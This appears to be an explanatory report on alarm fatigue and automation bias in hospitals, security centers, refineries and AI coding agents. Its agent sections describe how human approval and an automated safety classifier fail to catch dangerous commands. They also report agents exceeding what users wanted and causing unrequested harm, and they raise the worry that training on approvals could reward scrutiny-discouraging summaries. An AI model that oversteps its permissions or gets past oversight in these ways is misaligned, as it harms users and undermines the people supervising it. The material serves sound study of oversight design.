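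Changing who receives alerts may help more than changing the number of alerts. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, used another Epic model to predict when a patient's condition would worsen and sent its alerts straight to rapid response teams, which examine patients who may be in trouble. Mortality was 18% lower with the automated alerts (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). The teams also responded to more patients (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*).

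This fits the earlier reasoning about the burden of checking. Examining a patient who turns out to be fine is part of a rapid response team's job, but it interrupts a ward nurse's other work. Sending alerts to the team also removes the Swedish physician's problem of deciding whose alarm it is. But the study found an association, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the fall in deaths. More visits from an expert team might also help patients even if the model chose the patients rather badly.

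### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians who dismiss most of their alerts can still trust a computer too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46%.

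A larger experiment that year also measured how well clinicians did alone. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 of them to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without help, about three points higher with a reasonably good model, and 11 points lower with a deliberately biased one. Showing them which part of the X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly change their accuracy, which suggests that explanations may not make opaque systems easy to check.

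One difference between the systems clinicians ignore and those they follow is how often the systems have been right. Most sepsis alerts are false, while 70% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study were right. The same pattern appeared in the chemical-plant experiments among students who couldn't check their alarms.

Effort also affects how staff respond, since a busy nurse saves time by ignoring an alert that requires extra work, and a doctor saves time by accepting a suggested diagnosis. In the hospital studies, a system's track record and the effort involved usually favor the same response, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. The radiologists' results suggest that the ability to reach an independent judgment also matters, although even the most experienced radiologists followed a lot of bad advice.

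A sepsis alert could lead staff to rely on it too little or too much, depending on where the hospital sets the threshold. If the threshold is low, nurses have good reason to think that each alert is probably false. If the hospital raises it until most alerts are true, doctors may start giving antibiotics without examining the patient properly. They may also assume that a patient without an alert is safe, even though the model would miss many more cases at the higher threshold.

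## Security alerts and approval requests from AI agents

Many organizations have a security operations center, a team of analysts who watch the computer network for intruders. Checking a security alert is usually harder than looking in on a patient, because a competent attacker tries to resemble an ordinary user. Programmers who work with AI agents now do a similar job. The agent asks permission before it acts, and the programmer has to notice the rare request that would do damage.

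### What analysts mean by a false alert

Security tools raise an alert when network activity matches a rule that describes a known sign of attack. A central system combines related alerts and passes them to an analyst, who triages them, deciding which ones to investigate further.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 21 from seven centers. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." That figure is one analyst's estimate. A survey respondent put false positives much lower, reporting 50 real threats in every 200 alerts.

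Most of the alerts behind the 99% figure were what interviewees called "benign triggers" (nuisance alarms, in the terms used earlier), meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. For example, some companies knowingly run old versions of Java and get many correct warnings about them. Another company sold a product whose name matched a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert. Analysts use their knowledge of the customer to dismiss such alerts. One described being caught out by a sudden lack of traffic on a Friday, which turned out to be a day off in the customer's country.

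This is harder when analysts can't see why an alert fired. Commercial tools often describe an alert in one sentence without disclosing the rule behind it, and an incident responder said his team had lost respect for the alerts as a result. Analysts had more respect for alerts from rules they had written themselves. This fits the driving experiment in which alarms with a visible cause did little harm to trust.

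Analysts who monitored other companies' networks tended to forward even doubtful alerts, because they were afraid of missing something. Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of credit card data from the retailer Target. A new tool detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore forwarded the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically. Skepticism caused by false alerts may explain both decisions, but that is an inference.

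### How many alerts there are

The best measurements come from a single site, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million alerts from its network monitor between April 2018 and July 2022. Benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts, and failed attacks at least 27%. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack.

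That tiny share overstates how often an analyst would find a successful attack. It amounts to about 11,600 alerts, but only 11 attacks succeeded in the period, and the network alerts could not reveal four of those. The other seven occurred about once every seven months, among an average of more than 70,000 alerts a day. In one attack in 2021, nearly all of the roughly 1,100 related alerts came after the attacker had taken over a server and begun using it to probe other computers.

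The center had nine staff, so nobody read every alert, and since 2020 an automatic system has handled some of them. The center also protects an unusually open research network. Yang and colleagues don't expect their figures to hold everywhere.

Most figures for a typical security operations center come from companies that sell tools for handling alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) reports that teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and can't act on 67% of them. These numbers come from a survey of about 2,000 analysts by the vendor Vectra AI, which BetaNews' *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* also reports. Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) dates the survey to July 2023.

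The vendor Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 practitioners and managers. Techzine reports that the daily average in the vendor's surveys fell from 3,832 alerts in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, with 63% left unaddressed. Different people answered each survey, so the decline may not be real.

TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey that another vendor, Crogl, commissioned from the Ponemon Institute. The average organization had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to manage them, who investigated 37%. That would be about 229 investigations per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Either the respondents counted a brief look as an investigation or they were guessing. Most alerts plausibly go unexamined, but the surveys don't show whether those alerts mattered.

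### Do false alerts make analysts less accurate?

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect of false alarms on 51 volunteers at a university in North Carolina. Each judged 50 simulated alerts about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities too quickly to have traveled between them. A guide explained how to recognize innocent causes, such as software that disguises a user's location. Half of the alerts were real for one group, and 7 of the 50 for the other.

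The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer. Its median participant caught 86% of the real alerts, compared with 83% in the other group, but its average was lower, at 69% compared with 78%. The difference in averages could be chance, though with only seven real alerts per person, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

The paper also reports that the median share of escalated alerts that were real was 80% in the group with fewer false alerts and 33% in the group with more, and suggests that fewer false alerts would make analysts more accurate. The base rate alone can explain this difference. Working backward from the averages, the first group escalated about 28% of its false alerts, and the second about 23%. If the first group had judged the second group's alerts in the same way, only about 31% of its escalations would have been right. So people who saw more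 false alerts don't seem to have judged each one any worse. They could check every alert against the guide, like the chemical-plant students who had a quick check available, and the session lasted only an hour.

### AI that sorts the alerts

Software can also do some of the triage. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of systems that filter alerts, rank them, group them into incidents or help analysts interpret them. One such system, DeepCASE, reduced analysts' workload by more than 90% in its evaluation and underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases.

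In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work, mainly because there are too few realistic tests. Few of the studies they reviewed took place in working security centers. None of the public datasets they listed has all the records needed to fully test how well a system ranks alerts, including what analysts decided, how they investigated and how conditions changed over time. Two prominent studies of analysts using language models involved GPT-4, which is far behind current models. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that researchers have neglected field tests than that current AI would fail them.

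A filter that removes 90% of alerts without losing any real ones makes the remaining alerts ten times as likely to be real. But analysts no longer see what the filter discards, so they can't easily tell when it starts discarding real alerts.

### A permission request as an alarm

A coding agent writes software by running commands on a computer, and some commands can delete files or expose secrets. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Each request works like an alarm with a very lenient threshold, because the type of action triggers it, whether or not there is evidence of danger. If one request in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, the positive predictive value is 0.1%.

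A nurse can let a monitor beep, but an AI agent that requests approval waits for an answer, and the quickest way to clear the request is to approve it. A user who approves without reading is both ignoring an alarm and accepting a machine's recommendation, so the cry-wolf effect and automation bias are hard to tell apart.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work. About 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

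Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. The rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous requests will approve 99.9% of them all. Real users reject 30 times as many as that reviewer would, presumably because the agent often proposes something unhelpful. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, since a user may reject a safe plan because another approach seems better.

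### The planted commands

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no harmful effect if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, an AI system that decides whether to allow each action without asking the user.

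The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a tester could have stopped a command, the two together would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The testers were therefore a weaker backup than the earlier formula for combining an alarm and an operator predicts, because that formula assumes the two make errors independently.

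The testers had much less at stake than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They may have correctly reasoned that there was nothing to protect. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers guarding their own work did four times as well, they would block only about 54%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests. Anthropic describes this as people doing worse as sessions got longer. The drop could also occur without any decline in attention, because testers who approve everything instantly get through more requests in an hour than those who read them, and so could be overrepresented after the fiftieth request. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers saw a planted command that late, or whether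 it chose the timing at random.

The decline also matters less than the starting point. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands, or they may not have recognized the danger. The experiment doesn't show which, and training would help only if they hadn't recognized the danger.

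Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It built the classifier and sells Claude Code, and it reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. An independent replication would be valuable, preferably with developers working on their own projects. Still, the classifier blocked more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and a modest bias in the design would not produce a gap that large.

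Data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode. If auto mode sessions are flagged more often for trivial reasons, that would also lower the share with serious harm without auto mode being any safer.

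### When the classifier goes quiet

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to take over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real traffic and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic could have set the classifier to block actions more readily. Its fast first stage on its own missed 6.6% of those cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, more than 20 times the full classifier's rate.

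Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. The table compares the classifier with a user who performs like the testers and with a hypothetical careful user who catches 95% of the dangerous actions.

| | Requests or blocks | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User like the testers | 100,000 | 14 | 86 |
| Classifier | 483 | 83 | 17 |
| Careful user | 100,000 | 95 | 5 |

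The rates come from different tests, so the comparison is rough. But it shows why Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise approve everything, while still advising users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

The 17 dangerous actions that go ahead are another example of the problem of a reliable system that nobody checks. When the classifier lets an action through, it is right more than 99.9% of the time, so a user has good reason to stop watching. The remaining errors are also hard to spot. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up some work, and the classifier would count this as permission to overwrite the work's history. Such an action would probably look normal to someone skimming a log, too.

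A user who follows Anthropic's advice must go from barely watching the agent to reviewing it closely when the stakes are high. Fewer requests might leave the user more alert for these reviews, or out of practice. Anthropic compared people alone with the classifier alone, so its experiment doesn't show how well people handle the few requests that still reach them.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

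Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask how often an agent should stop for approval if each request makes the reviewer less reliable. In the model, a reviewer with capacity C judges the first C requests perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action on request number n is

1 − 0.02 × (n − C),

but never less than 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

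An AI "guard" gives each action a risk score and asks the reviewer about those above a threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review. A low one uses up the reviewer's attention on safe actions. Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions and found that the best policy lay between the extremes:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when asking about everything |
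|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, asking about every action was less safe than asking selectively. But this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says, and no human reviewers took part. The percentages are also a poor guide to practice because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. In ordinary use, where nearly all actions are safe, the best share of actions to ask about could be far lower.

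Selective asking helps only when the guard is reasonably good at spotting danger. In an invented example with the same fatigue curve, 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous and the reviewer's capacity is 25. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 will catch about 2.4 of the dangerous ones on average. If the guard instead selects 50 actions for review, including eight of the dangerous ones, the reviewer will catch about seven. But if those 50 include only two dangerous ones, the reviewer will catch fewer than two, and asking about everything would have been safer.

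The simulated reviewer in Turan's study also starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. When reviewers miss that many, asking them about a suspicious action achieves little, and it may be better for the guard to block it. The simulation doesn't test this, because its guard can only allow an action or ask about it.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, compared with 45 for the "cautious" one. Real people might differ more or less than this, but a threshold that suits one user may still annoy another or leave them exposed.

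### The dispute over human review

Hardly anyone in the 2026 literature defends asking people to approve everything. The disagreement is about whether to rely on people less or to help them review better.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the position paper that compares agents with Bainbridge's automated plants, favors helping the people who review agents' work. It proposes that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and that agents submit work for review in complete logical units. Employers could plant known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them, and move people between tasks before they tire. The paper also recommends that the reviewer not be the person who benefits from approval. Coding agents usually lack this separation, because the programmer who approves a command is also the one who wants the task finished.

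The paper acknowledges that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results. It also warns of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

Anthropic found that users reject many more plans than individual commands, which fits the idea of reviewing larger units of work. However, the position paper cites research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. Reviewing the plan well doesn't protect them if the agent then does something else.

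One of the three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Claude Code's users have adapted in one sense, by switching off approval requests, but this is hardly what people who expect adaptation have in mind.

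Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, they can help, but people need attention to read them and may trust a system more just because it gives explanations. The experiment in which explanations didn't protect clinicians from a biased model supports this reply.

The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. The paper replies that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now. This is a good answer to the claim that agents will stop making dangerous mistakes, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that an AI reviewer only has to be better than a hurried person. The planted-command experiment is fairly strong evidence for that more modest claim.

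As a compromise for submarine crews, Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to how busy the operator is. The system would estimate workload from the vessel's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, and handle more low-value alerts automatically at busy times. The busiest moments may also be when an intrusion would do the most harm, so the system would separately estimate the submarine's exposure to attack and show the operator more alerts when that exposure is high. Because automatic handling could make operators complacent, the system would also keep a record of every hidden alert, and people would regularly be required to review a sample. The design is untested, including its central assumption that a vessel's data can predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

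The pressure to automate review will grow as one person supervises more agents. One possible failure when agents interact is that oversight becomes saturated before people can intervene, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. In Turan's model, a reviewer with four equally active agents would reach capacity four times as fast as one with a single agent.

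An experiment could test the main disagreement. Developers working on their own projects would receive approval requests for either every action or only the few that a classifier selected, and the experimenters would plant a harmless command at a random point. If the developers who receive few requests catch most of the planted commands, a classifier and a human reviewer could work well together. If they catch as few as Anthropic's testers did, sending them only the suspicious actions would add little protection.

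## Design and training measures, and how well they work

Designers can try to make alarms more believable, so that operators respond to them, or to keep operators watching in case the alarm fails. Both kinds of measure have drawbacks. Some remove a few true alarms along with the false ones, and others give operators something new to rely on.

### Better evidence and stricter thresholds

Requiring two detectors to agree can make an alarm much more believable. In the earlier example, one case in 1,000 was a problem, and only 9% of alarms were true from a detector with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If a second detector with the same rates and independent errors has to agree, about 91% of alarms are true, and the pair still catches 98% of problems.

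Detectors' errors are rarely independent, though. If a change in temperature sets off both detectors in just one problem-free case in 1,000, the share of alarms that are true falls to about 48%.

In 2008, Anton Aboukhalil and colleagues tested software that canceled a heart-rhythm alarm if the patient's blood-pressure signal showed that the heart was beating normally. On 5,386 recorded alarms for critical heart rhythms in intensive care, it removed about 60% of the false alarms and, for most rhythms, none of the true ones. For ventricular tachycardia, it removed only 33% of the false alarms and also removed 9.4% of the true ones. No nurses took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would have responded faster to the remaining alarms.

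A stricter threshold costs less than new sensors, but it always makes the alarm miss more problems. The next table shows results for the alarm with a d′ of 4.65 from the earlier examples in a million cases, 1,000 of them problems.

| Share of alarms that are true | Problems detected | False alarms | Response rate needed to catch 900 problems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 29% | 967 | 2,390 | 93% |
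| 50% | 939 | 940 | 96% |

Moving from the lenient threshold in the top row to the strict one in the bottom row removes about 9,050 false alarms but misses 51 more problems, or one more for every 177 false alarms removed. The strict threshold may still be better if operators ignore many alarms. An operator who responds to 70% of alarms at the lenient threshold will catch 693 problems. If the same operator responds to 98% at the strict threshold, they will catch 920.

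Raising the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms only works with a good sensor. An alarm with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.32, like the one on the simulated mining drill, would have to miss about 93% of problems before half of its alarms were true.

Anna Zirk, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared alarm thresholds in *Do we really need more stages?*, a 2020 experiment with 60 students. The students did the chemical-plant task without any way to check the alarms, and 30% of the containers were faulty. One group had a lenient alarm that was right 43% of the time when it sounded, and another had a strict one that was right 69% of the time. Judging by the settings, the lenient alarm detected about 28 of every 30 faulty containers and the strict one about 22. Even so, students with the strict alarm let significantly fewer faulty containers through. The students in that group all made the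 same number of errors, presumably because they obeyed the alarm.

The experiment's scoring favored the strict alarm. As in the earlier chemical-plant experiments, both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so an alarm that was right 43% of the time wasn't worth responding to. In a refinery, where a miss can be thousands of times worse than a false alarm, operators have more reason to respond to a lenient alarm. The experiment is better evidence for matching the threshold to the operator's stakes than for strict thresholds in general.

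A stricter alarm also misses more problems, and operators who find that it is usually right may stop looking for the ones it misses.

### Delays and grouping

Many needless alarms stop on their own, so designers can program an alarm to wait a few seconds before it sounds. Matthias Görges and colleagues calculated in 2009 that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the ignored and ineffective alarms in an intensive care unit, and a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds. Industrial plants also use a deadband, which keeps an alarm from switching on and off when a reading hovers around the limit. For example, an alarm that sounds when a tank is 90% full might not reset until the level drops below 87%.

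A delay is cheap when a problem develops over hours and dangerous when it develops in seconds, as in the Uber crash in Tempe.

Grouping alarms may make a large number of them easier to handle, though it doesn't remove any. Uhack (2010) found in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* that people acknowledged and responded to alarms faster when the screen sorted them by category instead of by time. A 2011 follow-up at the same university, with 25 working pipeline and refinery operators, found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant. Experienced operators may already know how to pick out the important alarms from a list.

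### Alarms with more than two levels

An on-off alarm gives the same signal whether the evidence of a problem is weak or strong. A likelihood alarm has more levels, such as green for normal, amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. Their four-level alarm improved performance under heavy workload, but only four people took part in the experiment.

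In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey gave 60 people the chemical-plant task with either an on-off alarm or a three-level one. Both alarms produced 68 alerts in 100 trials. The three-level alarm showed 16 of them in red, 14 of which were true, and the other 52 in amber. People who couldn't check the containers obeyed about 70% of the on-off alarms. With the three-level alarm, they obeyed 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones. They also made fewer wrong decisions and got more of their other work done.

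People with the three-level alarm probably didn't catch more faults than those with the on-off alarm. Based on the experiment's settings, about 29 of the 68 alerts were true. If people obeyed true and false alerts of the same color equally often, those with the three-level alarm repaired 18 or 19 faulty containers, compared with about 20 for those with the on-off alarm. Nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in needless repairs, from about 27 to 13. In the 2020 experiment, users of a three-level alarm also tended to miss slightly more faults than users of the lenient on-off alarm, though the difference could be chance.

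Adding a fourth level helped somewhat. Zirk and colleagues' four-level alarm had warnings that were right 18% of the time, stronger warnings that were right 50% of the time, and alarms that were right 88% of the time. Ten of its 14 users ignored most of the weakest warnings, and half of the users obeyed nearly all of the stronger ones, in effect treating the system as a strict on-off alarm. About six of the 30 faulty containers set off only the weakest warning, so a user who ignored that level missed about a fifth of the faults.

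Users of the four-level alarm still distinguished good containers from faulty ones better than users of the lenient on-off alarm did. In a related experiment, reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels, more with three and the most with an on-off alarm. But a 1991 study by Shurtleff found no significant differences between alarms with four, six and eight levels. Having some way to tell strong evidence from weak probably matters more than the second or third extra level.

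These alarms grade how likely a problem is. The NTSB's proposal for air traffic conflict alerts would instead grade how severe the conflict is, so alerts graded as severe could still usually be false.

### Helping operators check an alarm

In the chemical-plant experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could quickly check whether an alarm was true. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Ernesto Bustamante in which only 18% of alarms were true. Extra information also helped people in that study tell true alarms from false ones.

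Checking alerts takes time away from other work, and a likelihood alarm can save some of that time. When Wiczorek and Manzey let people check alerts, those with an on-off alarm checked 92% of them. Those with a three-level likelihood alarm checked 92% of the amber alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and obeyed the rest. The two groups made about equally few wrong decisions, and the group with the three-level alarm completed more orders.

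This advantage seems fragile. Later experiments at the same Berlin university found no benefit from likelihood alarms when checking took more effort. In a 2008 experiment by Bustamante, where checking still left at least 12% uncertainty, it helped people with an on-off alarm but not those with a likelihood alarm. Designers can't assume that showing more data will help if the data are slow to read or inconclusive.

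### Alarm management since Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Lightning that morning had started a fire and upset several of the plant's processes. A valve that should have drained liquid from a vessel was stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid backed up into the system that burned off waste gas until a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

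The staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms. Honeywell (2005) cites research suggesting that an operator needs about one minute per alarm during a burst, so handling them all would have taken the two operators more than two hours each. They also had no overview screen comparing how much liquid was entering the vessel with how much was leaving.

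At Milford Haven, the plant was in obvious trouble and many of the alarms were probably true, but the operators couldn't find the few that mattered. This is a different problem from that of operators who stop watching because nothing ever goes wrong.

The accident helped make alarm management a separate discipline. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The current fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), aligned the guide's terms with the latest standards and added material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, first appeared in 2009, and its second edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The standard's committee was starting on a third edition, according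 to InTech (2022). The international version is IEC 62682, and its latest edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

The central measure is a review called rationalization, in which a team of operators and engineers goes through the alarms and decides what the operator should do about each one. HSE's guide says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If nobody can name a response, the team has a good reason to remove the alarm or turn it into an ordinary message. The team also assigns priorities. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), says that about 80% of alarms should have low priority and only about 5% high priority.

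Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with "bad actors," the alarms that repeat often and needlessly. The worst flickering track circuits on the Washington Metro would have been good candidates.

Suppression rules remove an alarm in conditions where it doesn't make sense. For example, a plant can automatically suppress the low-pressure alarm on a pump whenever the pump is off. An operator can also "shelve" a troublesome alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because an operator on the next shift may not know that an alarm is missing.

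The IChemE Safety Centre lists targets for large plants with a central control room, based on the 2016 ISA standard, its international counterpart and the third edition of EEMUA 191:

| Measure for each operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | less than 1% | more than 2.5% |
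| Alarms active for a day or more | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act on it and see the process recover.

### Are the targets right?

Researchers at Louisiana State University tested alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. Students handled alarms equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes but significantly more slowly at 20, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. Professionals coped better in a 2011 follow-up, and their response times differed significantly only between 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes.

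These results support a limit on peaks fairly well, and ten looks cautious for experienced operators. They don't directly support an average of one, since the students did just as well at ten. A lower average could still make sense over a 12-hour shift, or because operators have other work, but a short test of speed can't establish that.

The targets also limit the number of alarms but not the share that are false. A console that meets the average target still gives about 144 alarms a day, and all of them could be false. The IChemE Safety Centre treats poor alarm rates as a sign that operators will stop believing alarms, which is plausible, but an alarm log can't show what operators believe. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* found that most standards and guidelines focus on operators' alarm load and only a small fraction consider how operators respond. It proposes measuring how informative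 each alarm is and whether operators can act on it.

In principle, rationalization could raise the share of true alarms more than the targets suggest. Tanks begin to overfill much more often than explosions occur, so an alarm that prompts a small correction at the start of an overfill can be true much more often than an alarm for an explosion. Operators who regularly find that an alarm needs a response have less reason to discount it.

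Cutting alarms can also remove information that operators use. For example, an operator might use a harmless alarm as a reminder that a tank is filling. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting the number of alarms to a tenth, and organizations struggle to do this without reducing operators' awareness of the plant. A plant that removes an alarm should check who was using it and for what.

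### Practice with failures

Another measure is to let operators experience automation failures in training, so that they keep checking the system even when its alarms are silent. In the life-support simulation described earlier, people who had seen the aid fail checked its diagnoses more carefully, but some still followed bad advice.

In a 2016 study, Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell tested how well the effects of such training last. They split 45 people into three groups, which trained for three and a half hours with an automatic system that worked perfectly, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone worked with a system that missed some faults and misdiagnosed others. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the system gave a wrong diagnosis. Trust also differed between the groups after training,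 but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

People may learn to expect the particular failure they have practiced rather than failures in general. This is a serious problem for opaque systems, whose failures are hard to predict. The week's delay also makes this test more realistic than most, and the results suggest that a single training course won't keep people cautious for years. The earlier experiment with programmers and a coding agent suggests that the effect is even shorter.

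Returning a task to the operator now and then may work better. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with people who monitored an automated engine display while doing two manual tasks. Participants all noticed few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. This group noticed significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes than people who had automation throughout.

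The result is encouraging, but forty minutes is much shorter than a working life, and each handover could cause confusion about whether the operator or the automation is in control. Practice also has to cover the right skills. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' manual control had held up fairly well even without much practice, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognizing instrument failures. Flying by hand for a few minutes while the computer still navigates would not exercise those mental skills.

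Immediate feedback is another way to teach people how far to trust an aid, but its results are mixed. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students an aid designed to be either better or worse than they were at spotting faulty products. Telling them after every decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid and improved their accuracy, but it didn't stop those with the worse aid from following it. Most operators of reliable systems would get much less feedback, because their systems rarely fail.

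### Planted test cases and rotation

Airports show screeners fake threats to counter people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Weapons are far rarer than that in airport bags. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener a message that it was a test.

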